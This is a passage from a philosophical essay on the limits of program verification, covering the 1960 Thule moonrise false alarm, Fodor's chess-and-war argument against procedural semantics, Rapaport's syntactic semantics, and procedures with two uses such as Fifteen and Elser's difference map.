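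Later experience supports Barwise. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025), a verification researcher who took part in the dispute, says Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Engineers have verified every function of seL4, the core of an operating system, but they still test the code that the proofs assume is correct, the program's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended. Researchers found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. According to Paulson, the evidence suggests that bugs don't turn up in verified code.

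Testing can't replace proof, because a program that passes its tests can still fail on an input nobody tried. Paulson notes that a short drive tells an experienced motorist a lot about how a car will behave on other roads, but a computer is more like a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

Ladkin (2019) replies to Fetzer in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, that a specification may be logically equivalent to "true", so that any behaviour satisfies it. One line of logic then proves that a real program on real hardware meets its specification. This refutes the unqualified claim that nobody can verify a running program, but a silent bell would also satisfy such a specification. Fetzer needs his claim to hold only for specifications that rule out some physical outcome, which are the ones people care about.

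A useful precondition for the bell would state that the wire is whole and the power is on. In an earlier paper, *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin suggests "insulating" a specification from hardware failure. The requirement then becomes that the bell sounds if the hardware is working correctly. One can prove this given a suitable model of working hardware, and the proof is useful because an engineer who trusts it will check the wiring before the program.

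As with the sauce recipe, people must be able to check "working correctly" beforehand, here by testing the wire for current. But a wire that passes the test on Monday may break on Tuesday. A microphone beside the bell could detect that no sound had come, which is feedback again, but the microphone's wire could break too.

### The Moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland falsely reported a huge Soviet missile attack after the rising Moon reflected its signals. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the signals reached the command centre, NORAD, with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* puts the number of supposed missiles in the dozens. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, attributes the false warning to "echoes from the moon".

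Smith opens his paper with this incident. As he tells it, the people who met to assess the threat thought an attack very unlikely because international tension was not particularly high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith adds that when people first recognised the problem with the Moon, an attempt to override it failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

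The cable is a larger version of the wire to the bell. The false alarm, by contrast, didn't depend on anything being broken. The radar received real echoes from a real object, and the system treated them as missiles. According to Smith, the designers had not predicted the reflection.

Nobody had proved the 1960 system correct, so this isn't a recorded failure of a verified program. Smith argues that a proof would not have prevented the alarm. Suppose a much simplified specification required the system to report missiles whenever strong echoes came from above the horizon. A program proved to meet it would still have reported missiles at moonrise, because the rising moon returned such echoes.

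### Smith's two steps

Smith traces these failures to the way people build computer systems, which is to model the problem first and then write the program in terms of that model. Traffic light designers, for example, assume that vehicles contain a certain amount of metal and take a certain time to cross a junction. But bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger the metal detectors under the road, and Smith once saw a tractor only halfway across when the lights changed for the other road.

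In Smith's view, every model has to leave things out, because a model that included everything would be too complicated to use. But actions take place in the real world, which includes whatever the model omits, such as a tractor in the middle of a junction.

Smith pictures a model between the computer and the world. Model theory, a branch of logic, deals with the relation between the computer's representations and the model, and correctness proofs concern that relation. Smith says there is no theory of the relation between the model and the world. A proof can therefore establish that a program agrees with its model even when the model represents the world poorly.

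Barwise draws on Smith to distinguish the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system. A program can carry out its algorithm perfectly in a situation that requires a different one. To prove that the system does its real-world task, one would also need a reliable model of its surroundings and its users. Barwise thinks modelling a computer, or even the solar system, is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users. He says that many so-called bugs are failures to anticipate a situation or a use.

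Ladkin replies that almost everyone in software engineering already accepts that a proven program may not do what people intend. He also denies that leaving things out always distorts the subject. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl ignores their colour and taste but still gets the number right. This correction is fair, and it helps explain what went wrong at Thule. The system could have counted echoes accurately, but to report missiles it also had to classify what had caused them, and its designers had not allowed for the Moon.

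Ladkin locates the weak point in the statement of requirements, where designers try to match a formal text to what people want. Smith complicates this by asking whose wishes count. The public wants peace, the president thinks that requires a strong defence, and the request passes through officials, weapons designers and engineers until a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a wire. On the wide view, the technician's algorithm includes a goal, G, but each person in this chain could name a different one. The program may meet the technician's goal every time and still not bring the public peace.

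### Preconditions for a warning system

Once someone has thought of the Moon, it is easy to add a precondition that it be below the radar's horizon, and anyone can check this in advance because astronomers can predict moonrise. Adding the precondition means that the false alarm of 1960 no longer counts against the program's correctness. But the people who rely on the warning are no safer, because the program now has no guaranteed behaviour whenever the Moon is up, and an enemy can also predict when that will be. Unlike a cook, who can decide not to make hollandaise on the Moon, a warning system has to work at moonrise, so its procedure needs an extra branch that recognises lunar echoes and discounts them.

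The extra branch wouldn't help with the next unforeseen object. A precondition that covered all such objects would have to be "nothing except a missile returns echoes like these". To check it, someone would have to tell missiles apart from everything else, which is the warning system's job.

More sensors would also help less here than with the robot. The robot's list had an entry for block A's position, and a camera could have supplied the right value. At Thule the echoes were real, and a second radar of the same design, with the Moon in its view, might well have reported the same attack. The system also could not act first and learn from the result, as the robot at the conveyor belt could. Smith was writing about proposed systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles, and no one can recover from a mistaken launch.

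In 1960, information from outside the system, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts, helped. Smith sees a dilemma in this for designers. Little about human behaviour is provable, so a system is easier to verify if people have no part in it, but people may be needed to catch its errors, though they may also cause them. In another false alarm, an operator had mounted a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack on a spare computer, which then automatically took over from a faulty one. The staff briefly mistook the simulation for a real attack.

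Ladkin would include the operators through a conditional specification, which states how the system behaves if they follow their instructions. He argues that this can be as rigorous as any other specification, although it is harder to ensure that people follow their instructions. But someone has to write those instructions in advance, whereas the officers in 1960 could use the fact that Khrushchev was in New York without anyone having listed his travel plans as something to check.

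## One program for chess and for the Six-Day War

The robot's list gave the wrong position for block A, and the system at Thule classed echoes from the Moon as missiles. People could tell that something was wrong in both cases because they knew what the machine's symbols were supposed to stand for. The philosopher Jerry Fodor published an example in which a machine's symbols could stand for either of two things, and the way the machine runs gives no reason to choose one over the other.

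The example comes from *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), where Fodor took up a suggestion by another philosopher, Georges Rey. One computer simulates the Six-Day War, in which Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria in June 1967, and another runs a chess program. In the passage Rapaport quotes, what happens inside the two machines is "identical, step by step".

Suppose both programs use 64 numbered memory cells, one for each square of a chessboard or each patch of a map. A 1 in cell 29 stands for a white pawn on e4 in the chess program and for an Israeli tank company at a crossroads in the war program. When the 1 moves from cell 29 to cell 37, the electrical events are the same in both machines, but the chess player takes them as the pawn's advance to e5, and the officer takes them as the company's drive to the next village.

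Rapaport uses the case to ask whether there is one algorithm (the narrow view) or two (the wide view). Fodor used it to argue against a theory of what sentences mean.

### Sentences as programs

*Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett, 1991) describes the target of Fodor's paper as "AI in general and procedural semantics in particular". Procedural semantics is the view that the meaning of a word or sentence is the program a hearer translates it into. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed a version based on an analogy between human languages and programming languages. A computer first compiles a program, translating it into machine instructions, and then executes it. On his account, people do something similar with sentences.

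In the chess machine, the question "Is there a white pawn on e4?" might compile into three instructions: read cell 29; if it holds a 1, answer yes; otherwise, answer no. A command to advance the pawn would compile into instructions that change two cells, and a statement might compile into an instruction to store something. Because compiling and executing are separate stages, the theory allows someone to understand a command without obeying it.

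The main rival at the time was set-theoretical semantics, which assigns things in the world to expressions, such as the set of red things to the word "red". This specifies what the word applies to, but doesn't explain how a speaker learns it or what happens when a listener hears it. In *Procedural Semantics*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes defends the computer analogy as a better source of testable hypotheses about those mechanisms. But he concedes that the analogy alone won't solve many of the problems that set-theoretical semantics leaves open.

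### The argument from identical programs

Set out in full, the argument that the chess and war example supports is this:

1. According to procedural semantics, the meaning of a sentence is the program it compiles into.
2. So two sentences that compile into the same program have the same meaning.
3. A sentence about chess and a sentence about a war could compile into the same program.
4. Those two sentences would differ in meaning, since one could be true while the other was false.
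5. So the meaning of a sentence is not the program it compiles into.

The example supplies premise 3, because in the war machine the question "Is there a tank company at the crossroads?" also compiles into instructions to read cell 29 and answer yes if it holds a 1. Premise 4 is hard to deny, because a pawn could be on e4 while the crossroads was empty. If cell 29 then held a 1 in both machines, both would print "yes", but only the chess player would get a true answer.

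One diagnosis is that compiling is only translation. A compiler turns English sentences into machine code much as a traveller with a phrase book could turn French sentences into Hungarian ones without understanding either language. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, quotes Turner's similar complaint about compiled programs, that translation would "just pass the burden of meaning onto another language".

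Machine code does differ from Hungarian in that the machine acts on it. The instruction to read cell 29 makes the machine read cell 29, with no further translation. A defender of procedural semantics could say that the chain of translations ends there. But if the instruction's meaning consists in what the machine does with it, then the instruction is about cell 29, while the original question was about a pawn.

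### What the two domains must have in common

Premise 3 requires chess and the war to have the same structure. There must be a one-to-one matching, h, between all the situations in the chess domain and all those in the war domain. It must also preserve transitions, meaning that chess allows a step from situation x to situation y exactly when the war allows a step from h(x) to h(y). If the programs take input and give output, the matching must pair these too, so that typing a move in one use corresponds to typing an order in the other.

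A small case meets the condition. A chess king alone on a strip of three squares, a, b and c, can step to a neighbouring square. A patrol moves along a road between a north post, a middle post and a south post. If a corresponds to north, b to middle and c to south, every step the king can take matches a step the patrol can take. The same program works for both. It stores a number from 1 to 3 and adds or subtracts 1 on request, unless the result would fall outside that range.

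If engineers then build a track directly between the north and south posts, the matching fails. The patrol can now go from any post to either of the others, while the king on square a can still move only to b. No other pairing of squares with posts would work, since two of the squares have only one neighbour each and every post now has two.

Real chess and a real war are much less likely to match. White has exactly 20 legal opening moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights, and Black has 20 replies to each. The war would therefore need exactly 20 possible first steps, with 20 possible responses to each. Armies also don't take turns as chess players do, and an attack on a crossroads may fail, whereas a legal capture in chess always succeeds. Chess players can see every piece on the board, but the Six-Day War opened with a surprise air attack on Egyptian airfields.

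However, the war program contains only a model of the war, and Smith's point about traffic lights applies here too, since every model leaves things out. A designer could divide the Sinai into 64 areas, let the armies move in turn, and make every attack succeed. The program could then match a chess program, but it would be of little use to most historians. Making the simulation more faithful would make its structure less like that of chess.

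It also matters whether the matching has to cover one run or all possible runs. One run is trivial to match. A recorded game with forty moves on each side has eighty steps. If we divide the six days of war into eighty equal stages of 108 minutes, a program that counts from 1 to 80 can replay both, given a separate book that lists what each number stands for. But a machine that only counts is not running a chess program, because it could not respond if an opponent made a different move. A program that can play chess must handle every legal move, so the matching must include moves that nobody ever makes.

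### Whether a possible case is enough

Premise 3 says only that two such sentences could share a program. That is enough against a theory that says what meaning is. If the meaning of a sentence simply is its program, the same program must bring the same meaning in every possible case, and a single possible exception refutes the theory. It doesn't matter that no programmer has written Rey's program, and the king and the patrol would do in place of chess and the war. (Scientists have also found real procedures with two uses.)

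A defender could object that three numbers are too few for the program to be about a king or a patrol. Perhaps a symbol gets a definite meaning only in a large program, whose structure is rich enough to fit just one part of the world. The objection has some force, because each rule a programmer adds to the chess program excludes a great many wars that the program could otherwise describe.

But any chess program, however large, can also be read as a program about numbers. The machine stores each position as a number, and its instructions turn one number into another, so someone could describe the whole program without mentioning chess. The numbers match the positions exactly because the programmer set them up that way. Probably nobody wants a program for that peculiar arithmetic, as the defender may reply, but what people want isn't part of the program either.

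Even if a program did fit only one part of the world, someone would have to compare it with the world to find out which part. Its meaning would then depend on how the program fits something else. This may be a reasonable theory of meaning, but it differs from the theory that the meaning is the program itself.

### Playing and simulating

Rapaport wonders in passing whether the chess machine simulates a game or actually plays one. People can play chess by post, without a shared board, so a printed "e2 to e4" can be a real move, but printing "tank company to the crossroads" does not move any tanks. The same output can therefore be part of a real game in one room and only a description of a battle in another.

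The printout is a move because an opponent has agreed to play by the rules and will answer it. Neither the opponent nor the agreement is in the machine. If an officer with a map takes the opponent's place, the machine stops playing chess even though its operation has not changed.

### The formality condition

Fodor still defended a computational theory of mind for the rest of his career, and he built into it the feature that makes the chess and war example possible. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, Fodor (1980) argues that psychologists should accept a "formality condition", which says that mental processes have access only to the formal, nonsemantic properties of mental representations. These are roughly their shape and arrangement, not what they are about. The chess machine meets this condition because it can test whether cell 29 holds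 a 1 but not whether the 1 stands for a pawn.

Fodor reprinted the two papers one after the other in *Representations* (1981), and their arguments complement each other. If mental processes operate only on the form of representations, and two machines can share all their formal processes while one deals with chess and the other with a war, then the processes alone don't determine what a representation is about. In his later work Fodor looked to relations between the mind and the world to explain what does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he held that mental representations are sentence-like structures in the brain, with both a syntax and a semantics.

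This left Fodor with a version of the problem he had raised for procedural semantics. Brook (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, asks whether computational processes could correctly "track" content if content consists in a relation between the brain and the world. Computational properties are internal, so it is hard to see how they could ensure that an external relation holds. Fodor himself compared this to expecting that having ears would guarantee having siblings.

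The philosopher Stephen Stich had raised an earlier form of the worry, and Fodor had an answer to it. In most sciences, Fodor said, laws are stated in one vocabulary and the mechanisms that sustain them are described in another, one level down. A law of psychology might therefore be stated in terms of content (chess players who notice a threat to the queen usually respond to it), while the mechanism underneath only compares and changes symbols.

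Distinguishing the two levels answers the objection that a science can't have laws about content if its mechanisms aren't sensitive to content, but it doesn't explain why this mechanism sustains this law. In Rey's example, the same mechanism could sustain a different law, that commanders who notice a threat to their headquarters usually respond to it.

### In defence of procedures

Johnson-Laird replied to Fodor in the same volume of the journal *Cognition* with "What's wrong with grandma's guide to procedural semantics". Fodor responded with the three-page "In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird" (1979). In a later review of the debate, Wilks asks whether a program can embody the meaning of an utterance, and compares the procedural view with theories that explain meaning through truth conditions, use, or the acts speakers perform.

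Johnson-Laird's compile-and-execute theory could be defended against the example, because it gives general knowledge a role in the lexicon, the mental dictionary people use to compile sentences. Someone's entry for "pawn" might record that pawns are often wooden and fit between two fingers, and their entry for "tank" that tanks have crews and burn fuel. A sentence containing "pawn" would then compile into a different program from one containing "tank", and premise 3 would be false of any ordinary speaker.

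This is a good reason to doubt that anybody's thoughts about chess match their thoughts about war step by step, but it only postpones the difficulty for the theory. The entry for "pawn" now includes a symbol for wood, and the entry for "tank" includes a symbol for fuel, so the theory's defenders still have to explain what makes those symbols stand for wood and fuel. Adding more entries makes an accidental match less likely, but each entry consists of further symbols whose meanings also need explaining.

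Another defence is to limit what the theory claims. Suppes wanted to use the computer analogy to form hypotheses about how people learn and use language. A theory of that kind can succeed without explaining why "pawn" refers to pawns, just as a theory of how people do long division can succeed without explaining what numbers are. Rey's example doesn't count against such a theory. But this defence gives up the claim under attack, premise 1, that the meaning of a sentence is its program.

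### Cameras, arms and a war room

So far both machines have had only a keyboard and a printer. Suppose an engineer mounts a camera above a chessboard and connects it to the chess machine, so that cell 29 holds a 1 when a white pawn is on e4 and a 0 when the square is empty. A mechanical arm moves the pawn when the 1 moves to cell 37. The war machine gets its data from aircraft over the Sinai and sends its orders by radio. It is now natural to say that cell 29 stands for a pawn in the chess machine and for tanks in the war machine, whatever anyone thinks about it, because those are the things that cause the 1.

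Rapaport calls such devices transducers, and notes that a computer without them would be cut off from its surroundings. He also insists that the computation is separate from the interaction with the world, and that this is why one computation can have several interpretations. So if the camera determines whether the program is about pawns or tanks, it does so from outside the computation. This supports Fodor's conclusion against procedural semantics, because the compiled program doesn't contain the causal connection that determines its interpretation.

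A defender could try to include the connection in the meaning of "pawn" and "tank". Recognising a pawn in a camera image takes a lot of computing, and the steps that pick out a small round-headed piece on a chequered board are unlike those that pick out a column of vehicles in sand. If these routines are part of what the words mean, the two machines do not go through the same internal steps after all. This is a good objection to Rey's example as it stands, since any machine that finds its own pawns and tanks will probably contain different instructions for each.

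But the tie can return even with all the cameras in place. In a war room, officers could represent the front on an ordinary chessboard, with a white pawn for each tank company, and move the pieces as reports come in. The same camera would hang over the board, connected to the same machine, with similar images to those in the chess club and identical recognition routines. Yet in the war room, the general would learn something about tanks from a 1 in cell 29.

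To tell the two rooms apart, one has to trace the causes back past the camera and the piece to the officer who moved it and the report the officer had received. Tracing them that far also makes it less definite what cell 29 stands for. In the war room, the cell responds to light on the lens, to a wooden piece and to a tank company, so anyone who says it stands for the tanks has to explain why it doesn't stand for the light or the piece. The obvious explanation is the officers' purposes, but then the machine's content would depend on its users, as it did when they only typed.

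### Meaning from relations inside the program

Rapaport's own view, which he calls "syntactic semantics", goes in the opposite direction. He uses both words broadly, so the name is less contradictory than it sounds. For him, syntax is the study of the properties and relations of things within a single domain, and semantics is the study of relations between two domains. Grammar and the layout of a city both count as syntax, while matching a map to the city counts as semantics.

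His argument, as Rapaport gives it, starts from the idea that one can understand a domain by relating it to another that one already understands. If one could understand that second domain only by relating it to a third, and so on, the process would never end. So there must be some domain that one understands on its own terms, by being familiar with its parts and how they are related. This is syntactic understanding, and all understanding gained by relating one domain to another finally rests on it.

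In a computer, a symbol gets an internal meaning from its connections with other symbols and with the instructions that use it. *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* places theories of this type in a "New Testament" tradition, in which an expression's meaning depends on its role in a language. In the rival "Old Testament" tradition, meaning depends on the expression's relation to things in the world.

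Rapaport illustrates internal meaning with Karel the Robot, a system for teaching beginners to program. Karel has an instruction "turnleft", which turns it 90 degrees anticlockwise, but no instruction for turning right. A student can define one by giving a sequence of three left turns the name "turnright". Karel then ends up facing the way it would after a right turn, but Rapaport points out that it still can't turn right, only three quarters of the way round to the left. The word "turnright" has an external meaning for the student, who knows about right turns, but for the program its only meaning is its connection with those three instructions.

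Rapaport cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's warning that naming a subroutine does not automatically give it the meaning of the name. Replacing "turnright" with "g34" throughout the program does not change how Karel moves. It also leaves the program's internal connections intact, and on Rapaport's view these are what matter. One informative connection is that "turnright" followed by "turnleft" leaves Karel facing the way it began.

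Those connections still don't determine which way Karel turns. Suppose a factory wires one robot backwards, so that "turnleft" makes it turn 90 degrees clockwise. "Turnright" consists of three of these turns, so it leaves the robot facing left. "Turnright" followed by "turnleft" still returns the robot to its original direction, and every other relation within the program is also unchanged.

Chess and the war raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. By assumption, the two programs share all their internal relations, so each symbol has the same role in both. If meaning comes only from those relations, the symbol for a pawn and the symbol for a tank company have the same meaning. The programmers may have used different names in the code, but given McDermott's warning, no one can rely on those names.

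Rapaport could answer that a program can internalize the world. He observes that if we combine a program's symbols and the things they stand for into a single domain, the relations between them become relations within that domain, and therefore syntactic. But putting the chessboard in the same domain as the machine doesn't put it inside the machine. In practice he has perception in mind, in which a computer forms internal representations of what it receives. These are inside the machine, but if the sequence of internal states is the same in both cases, as Fodor's example requires, the representations are the same too.

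Shapiro would write the difference into the algorithm: to play chess, do R, where the variables of R range over chess pieces and a board; to simulate a battle, do R, where they range over soldiers and a battlefield. A human reader can then tell the two apart. But if the phrase "chess pieces" is only another string in the machine's memory, it needs an interpretation as much as the 1 in cell 29 does.

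Rapaport would do better to accept the result. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, he argues that only the internal, first-person factor is needed to explain how someone understands, and that truth conditions belong to an external, third-person view. From the inside, then, the two machines don't differ, and only an observer can say that one result is true of a chessboard and the other of the Sinai. Rapaport also holds that the question of what a Turing machine does has one syntactic answer and a semantic answer for each interpretation, so here it has three answers.

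The position is consistent but has a drawback. In *Epistemology and Cognition*, Fetzer (1991) summarises Neil Jahren's objection that Rapaport's defence of syntactic semantics assumes what it sets out to prove. Rey's example shows where the assumption would have to come in. Someone who asks whether a machine understands chess usually wants to know whether it understands chess in particular. On Rapaport's account, the internal relations that make up the machine's understanding would be the same even if it had never had any connection with chess.

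## Real procedures with two uses

Fodor's argument needed only a possible case, one program that could serve for both chess and the Six-Day War. Real cases help us judge how much two uses must share to count as uses of one procedure. Two simple games match exactly, but the uses of a method from X-ray physics, which Rapaport calls a real example of the same kind as Fodor's, match less closely than they first appear to.

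### Fifteen and noughts and crosses

In the game of Fifteen, two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, and no digit can be chosen twice. The first player to hold three digits that sum to 15 wins. In Lee's version (*Game, Set, and Match*, 2018), the players pick up cards numbered from one to nine.

Exactly eight sets of three digits win. Sorting them by their largest digit shows that none is missing:

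- with 9: 9 + 5 + 1 and 9 + 4 + 2
- with 8: 8 + 6 + 1, 8 + 5 + 2 and 8 + 4 + 3
- with 7: 7 + 6 + 2 and 7 + 5 + 3
- with 6: 6 + 5 + 4

No winning set has a largest digit of 5 or less, because 5 + 4 + 3 is only 12.

Now write the digits in a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum:

```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

The square has three rows, three columns and two diagonals, and these eight lines are the eight winning sets. So choosing a digit in Fifteen amounts to marking a square in noughts and crosses. In a mathematics column for the University of Toronto, the writer advises players who find Fifteen unfamiliar to picture such a grid and put an X or an O in it at each turn. Here is one game in both forms:

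| Turn | Player | Digit | Square | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 5 | Centre | |
| 2 | Second | 7 | Top middle | |
| 3 | First | 6 | Top right | Threatens 4 (5 + 6 + 4, a diagonal) |
| 4 | Second | 4 | Bottom left | Blocks |
| 5 | First | 8 | Bottom right | Threatens 2 (5 + 8 + 2) and 1 (6 + 8 + 1) |
| 6 | Second | 2 | Top left | Blocks one threat and threatens 9 (2 + 4 + 9) |
| 7 | First | 1 | Middle right | Wins with 6 + 8 + 1, the right-hand column |

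The second player's mistake was taking the 7. Experienced players of noughts and crosses respond to an opening move in the centre by taking a corner, and the corners of this square hold the even digits. A newcomer to Fifteen would have little reason to think that the safe replies to 5 are 2, 4, 6 and 8.

Math-Frolic (2014) retells a story by Martin Gardner in which a fairground operator uses this fact to play Fifteen for money. He consults a hidden card with the magic square on it and never loses. djplaner reports in *Number Scrabble* that Herbert Simon used the same game to show how much representation matters in design.

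The operator and his customer play the same game by different procedures, since he looks for lines while the customer adds. So a match between two games doesn't yet give us one procedure with two uses. Rules tell players what they may do, not what to do. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hill excludes games from algorithms for a similar reason, that they are not given as commands.)

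Suppose a program supplies the missing procedure. It has nine memory cells, numbered 1 to 9, each holding 0 for "free" or a 1 or 2 for the player who took it. After every move it checks the eight winning sets of cells, and if one player has filled a whole set, it lights that player's lamp. It chooses its own moves from a fixed table. With nine numbered keys in a row, people can use this machine to play Fifteen. If someone rearranges the keys into the pattern of the magic square and removes the numbers, people can use it to play noughts and crosses, although nothing inside has changed. Every legal move in one game matches a legal move in the other, which would almost certainly not be true of chess and a real war.

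### An X-ray method that solves Sudoku

The Cornell physicist Veit Elser worked on a problem in X-ray imaging. When X-rays scatter from a very small specimen, a detector can record the strength of the scattered waves (their moduli) but not the position of their crests (their phases). Physicists use the Fourier transform to break an image into such waves, and someone who wants the image has to recover the missing phases.

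Elser, in *Phase retrieval by iterated projections*, treats this as a case of a more general problem, that of finding something with two properties when it is easy to find things with either property alone. An image of N pixels is a list of N numbers, so it is a point in N-dimensional space. The images with the first property form a set A, those with the second form a set B, and the solution lies in both. The projection of a point x onto A, written A(x), is the point of A nearest to x, and B(x) is likewise the point of B nearest to x.

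The obvious method is to project onto one set, then the other, and repeat, but this can get stuck. Suppose the space is a line, A contains the numbers 0 and 5, and B contains 1 and 5. The solution is 5. Starting at 0.4, the search moves to 1, the nearest point of B, then to 0, the nearest point of A, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Elser's difference map combines the projections differently. Each round replaces x by

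x + β [ A( (1 + 1/β) B(x) − x/β ) − B( (1 − 1/β) A(x) + x/β ) ]

Here β is a number other than zero, chosen by the user, that affects how far x moves in each round. When β is 1 the formula shrinks to

x + A( 2B(x) − x ) − B(x)

On the line, from the same start, the shorter formula gives:

| x | B(x) | 2B(x) − x | Nearest point of A to that | New x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
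| −0.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 3.4 | 5 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 |

The search stops at 3.4, which is in neither set, but both projections now give 5, which is the solution. In the first round, x moved away from the near miss between 0 and 1 by the size of the gap, and Elser shows that the map generally escapes such traps this way. Since x stays still only when the two projected points coincide, a search that has stopped has found a solution.

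The difference map isn't guaranteed to stop, though. If A and B have no point in common, x never settles, and even if they do, the search may take a long time. Elser writes that there are no practical algorithms for phase retrieval, meaning procedures that guarantee a solution with an amount of computation that grows modestly with the size of the problem. Clause 2 of Rapaport's definition requires an algorithm to halt, so the difference map becomes one only when someone limits the number of rounds, just as the cook's whisking is limited to ten minutes.

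### The constraints in each use

For imaging, A might contain every image that is blank outside a known region and has no negative pixels. To project onto A, the program sets to zero every pixel that is negative or outside the region. B contains every image whose wave strengths match the detector's readings. To project onto B, the program breaks the image into waves, corrects each wave's strength without changing its phase, and reassembles the image.

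Elser tested this on an artificial picture of 192 by 192 pixels, starting from random numbers, and recovered it almost perfectly after about 5,000 rounds. When he replaced the first constraint with a list of the picture's pixel values, without their positions, about 100 rounds were enough. He adds that this list was too specific to the picture to count as prior knowledge. *Not Just A Sudoku Solver* reports that researchers also used the method on noisy, incomplete data from real yeast cells to produce detailed images, published in 2005. But *Direct Phasing of Protein Crystals with Continuous Iterative Projection Algorithms* (2026) reports low success rates for the difference map on protein crystals.

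In *A radically different method for solving problems* (2025), Elser recalls meeting the formula at a workshop on microscopy without lenses. He appreciated how general it was only after curiosity led him to try it on other problems, including puzzles. One was the nonogram, in which a player shades squares in a grid to fit rules for each row and column. Elser keeps two copies of the grid, one that obeys the row rules and one that obeys the column rules, and a second constraint requires the copies to agree.

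Sudoku fits the same pattern. For each of the 81 cells and each of the nine digits, let a 1 mean that the cell holds the digit and a 0 that it doesn't. This takes 729 numbers. Make four copies of them, one for each rule:

- every cell holds exactly one digit
- every row holds each digit once
- every column holds each digit once
- every three-by-three box holds each digit once

A contains the points where each copy obeys its own rule. Each rule divides its copy into groups of nine numbers and requires exactly one number in each group to be 1, so the program projects onto A by changing the largest number in each group to 1 and the others to 0. B contains the points where all four copies are the same and agree with the printed clues. The program projects onto B by filling in the clues and replacing each remaining number with the average of its four copies. A point in both sets is a solved puzzle.

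Elser, Rankenburg and Thibault (2007), in *Searching with iterated maps*, applied a map of this type to both Sudoku and protein folding. An earlier announcement, *Physicist's algorithm simplifies biological imaging* (2006), claimed that the method solves all Sudoku puzzles. The mathematics of the map doesn't guarantee that every search stops, so this claim is more safely read as a report that the method had worked well in practice. Freiberger (2006), in *Forget Sudoku and smile for the camera*, points out that Sudoku algorithms already existed, and that the surprise was that one algorithm had two uses.

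### "A few modifications"

Rapaport says the method solves Sudoku "with a few modifications", which matches the wording of *Veit Elser*, a short author's note in American Scientist. To turn the imaging program into the Sudoku program, a programmer has to change the number of values in x, both projection routines, and the way of reading off the answer. Only the update formula and the test for stopping stay the same.

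The two uses share a scheme with two blanks, A and B, which each use fills with different instructions. Fodor's example requires more, because his two machines go through identical steps. Someone can move the keys of the Fifteen machine without changing its program.

A programmer could get rid of the modifications by putting both pairs of projection routines into one long program, with a switch at the start for "image" or "puzzle". But a payroll program and a chess program could be joined in the same way, and few people would conclude that paying wages and playing chess are one procedure. The executor follows only one branch at a time, as with the two sets of directions on the Denver cake mix.

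### Four standards of sameness

The joined program shows that identical text can be too loose a standard. It can also be too strict, since adding a comment changes the text.

A second standard compares runs, the sequences of states that a machine passes through. The nine-cell program has the same run for Fifteen as for noughts and crosses whenever the players press corresponding keys. Elser's two uses can't share a run, because even their starting states differ in size. His test image needs 36,864 numbers, and the Sudoku arrangement above needs 2,916.

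Bisimulation is a standard that ignores how a system is built and compares what it can do at each stage. Draw each system as a set of states joined by arrows, and label every arrow with an action. A bisimulation is a way of pairing states from the two systems so that, whenever s is paired with t:

- if an arrow labelled a leads from s to some state s′, then an arrow labelled a leads from t to some state t′ that is paired with s′
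- the same holds in the other direction, from t to s

Two systems are bisimilar if some such pairing includes their starting states.

A ticket machine has two states, "waiting" and "paid". A coin takes it from waiting to paid, and issuing a ticket takes it back. A second machine has states 0 and 1, with a coin leading from 0 to 1 and a ticket from 1 to 0. If we pair waiting with 0 and paid with 1, each machine can match every move of the other and end in the paired state, so the machines are bisimilar. A third machine is like the second but can also accept another coin in state 1 and stay there. The first machine can't match that extra coin from "paid", so the first and third are not bisimilar. The third can still do everything the first can, so computer scientists say that it simulates the first.

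In *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts* (2018), Angius and Primiero use these relations to sort copies of programs and devices by comparing their specifications. An exact copy is bisimilar to its original. An inexact copy has all the original's behaviour and some additional behaviour, as the third ticket machine does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Primiero later also made bisimulation the test of whether two machines implement the same algorithm.

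The loosest of the four standards asks only for a common abstract scheme, such as Elser's formula with its blanks. With the nine-cell program for the games and separate programs for Elser's two uses, the standards count procedures as follows:

| Standard | Fifteen and noughts and crosses | X-ray imaging and Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | One | Two |
| Same run | One | Two |
| Bisimulation | One if "choose 5" and "mark the centre" count as the same action, otherwise two | Two, unless the labels are very coarse |
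| Same abstract scheme | One | One |

Bisimulation compares labelled actions, so whether the two games are bisimilar depends on which labels someone chooses. If the labels are like "write 1 in cell 5", the games are bisimilar. If they are "choose 5" and "mark the centre", the games have no action in common until someone uses the magic square to translate. Someone who holds the narrow view will prefer the first set of labels, and someone who holds the wide view may prefer the second. The definition of bisimulation is exact, but it can't settle their disagreement, because each side can choose labels that give its own answer.

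Very coarse labels make the test too easy to pass. One could draw each of Elser's searches with two states, "searching" and "finished", and two actions, "try again" and "stop". The two searches would then be bisimilar, but both would also be bisimilar to whisking hollandaise until it is thick. The description has to include the formula to distinguish the procedure that imaging and Sudoku share from making hollandaise.

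### Goals that can't come apart

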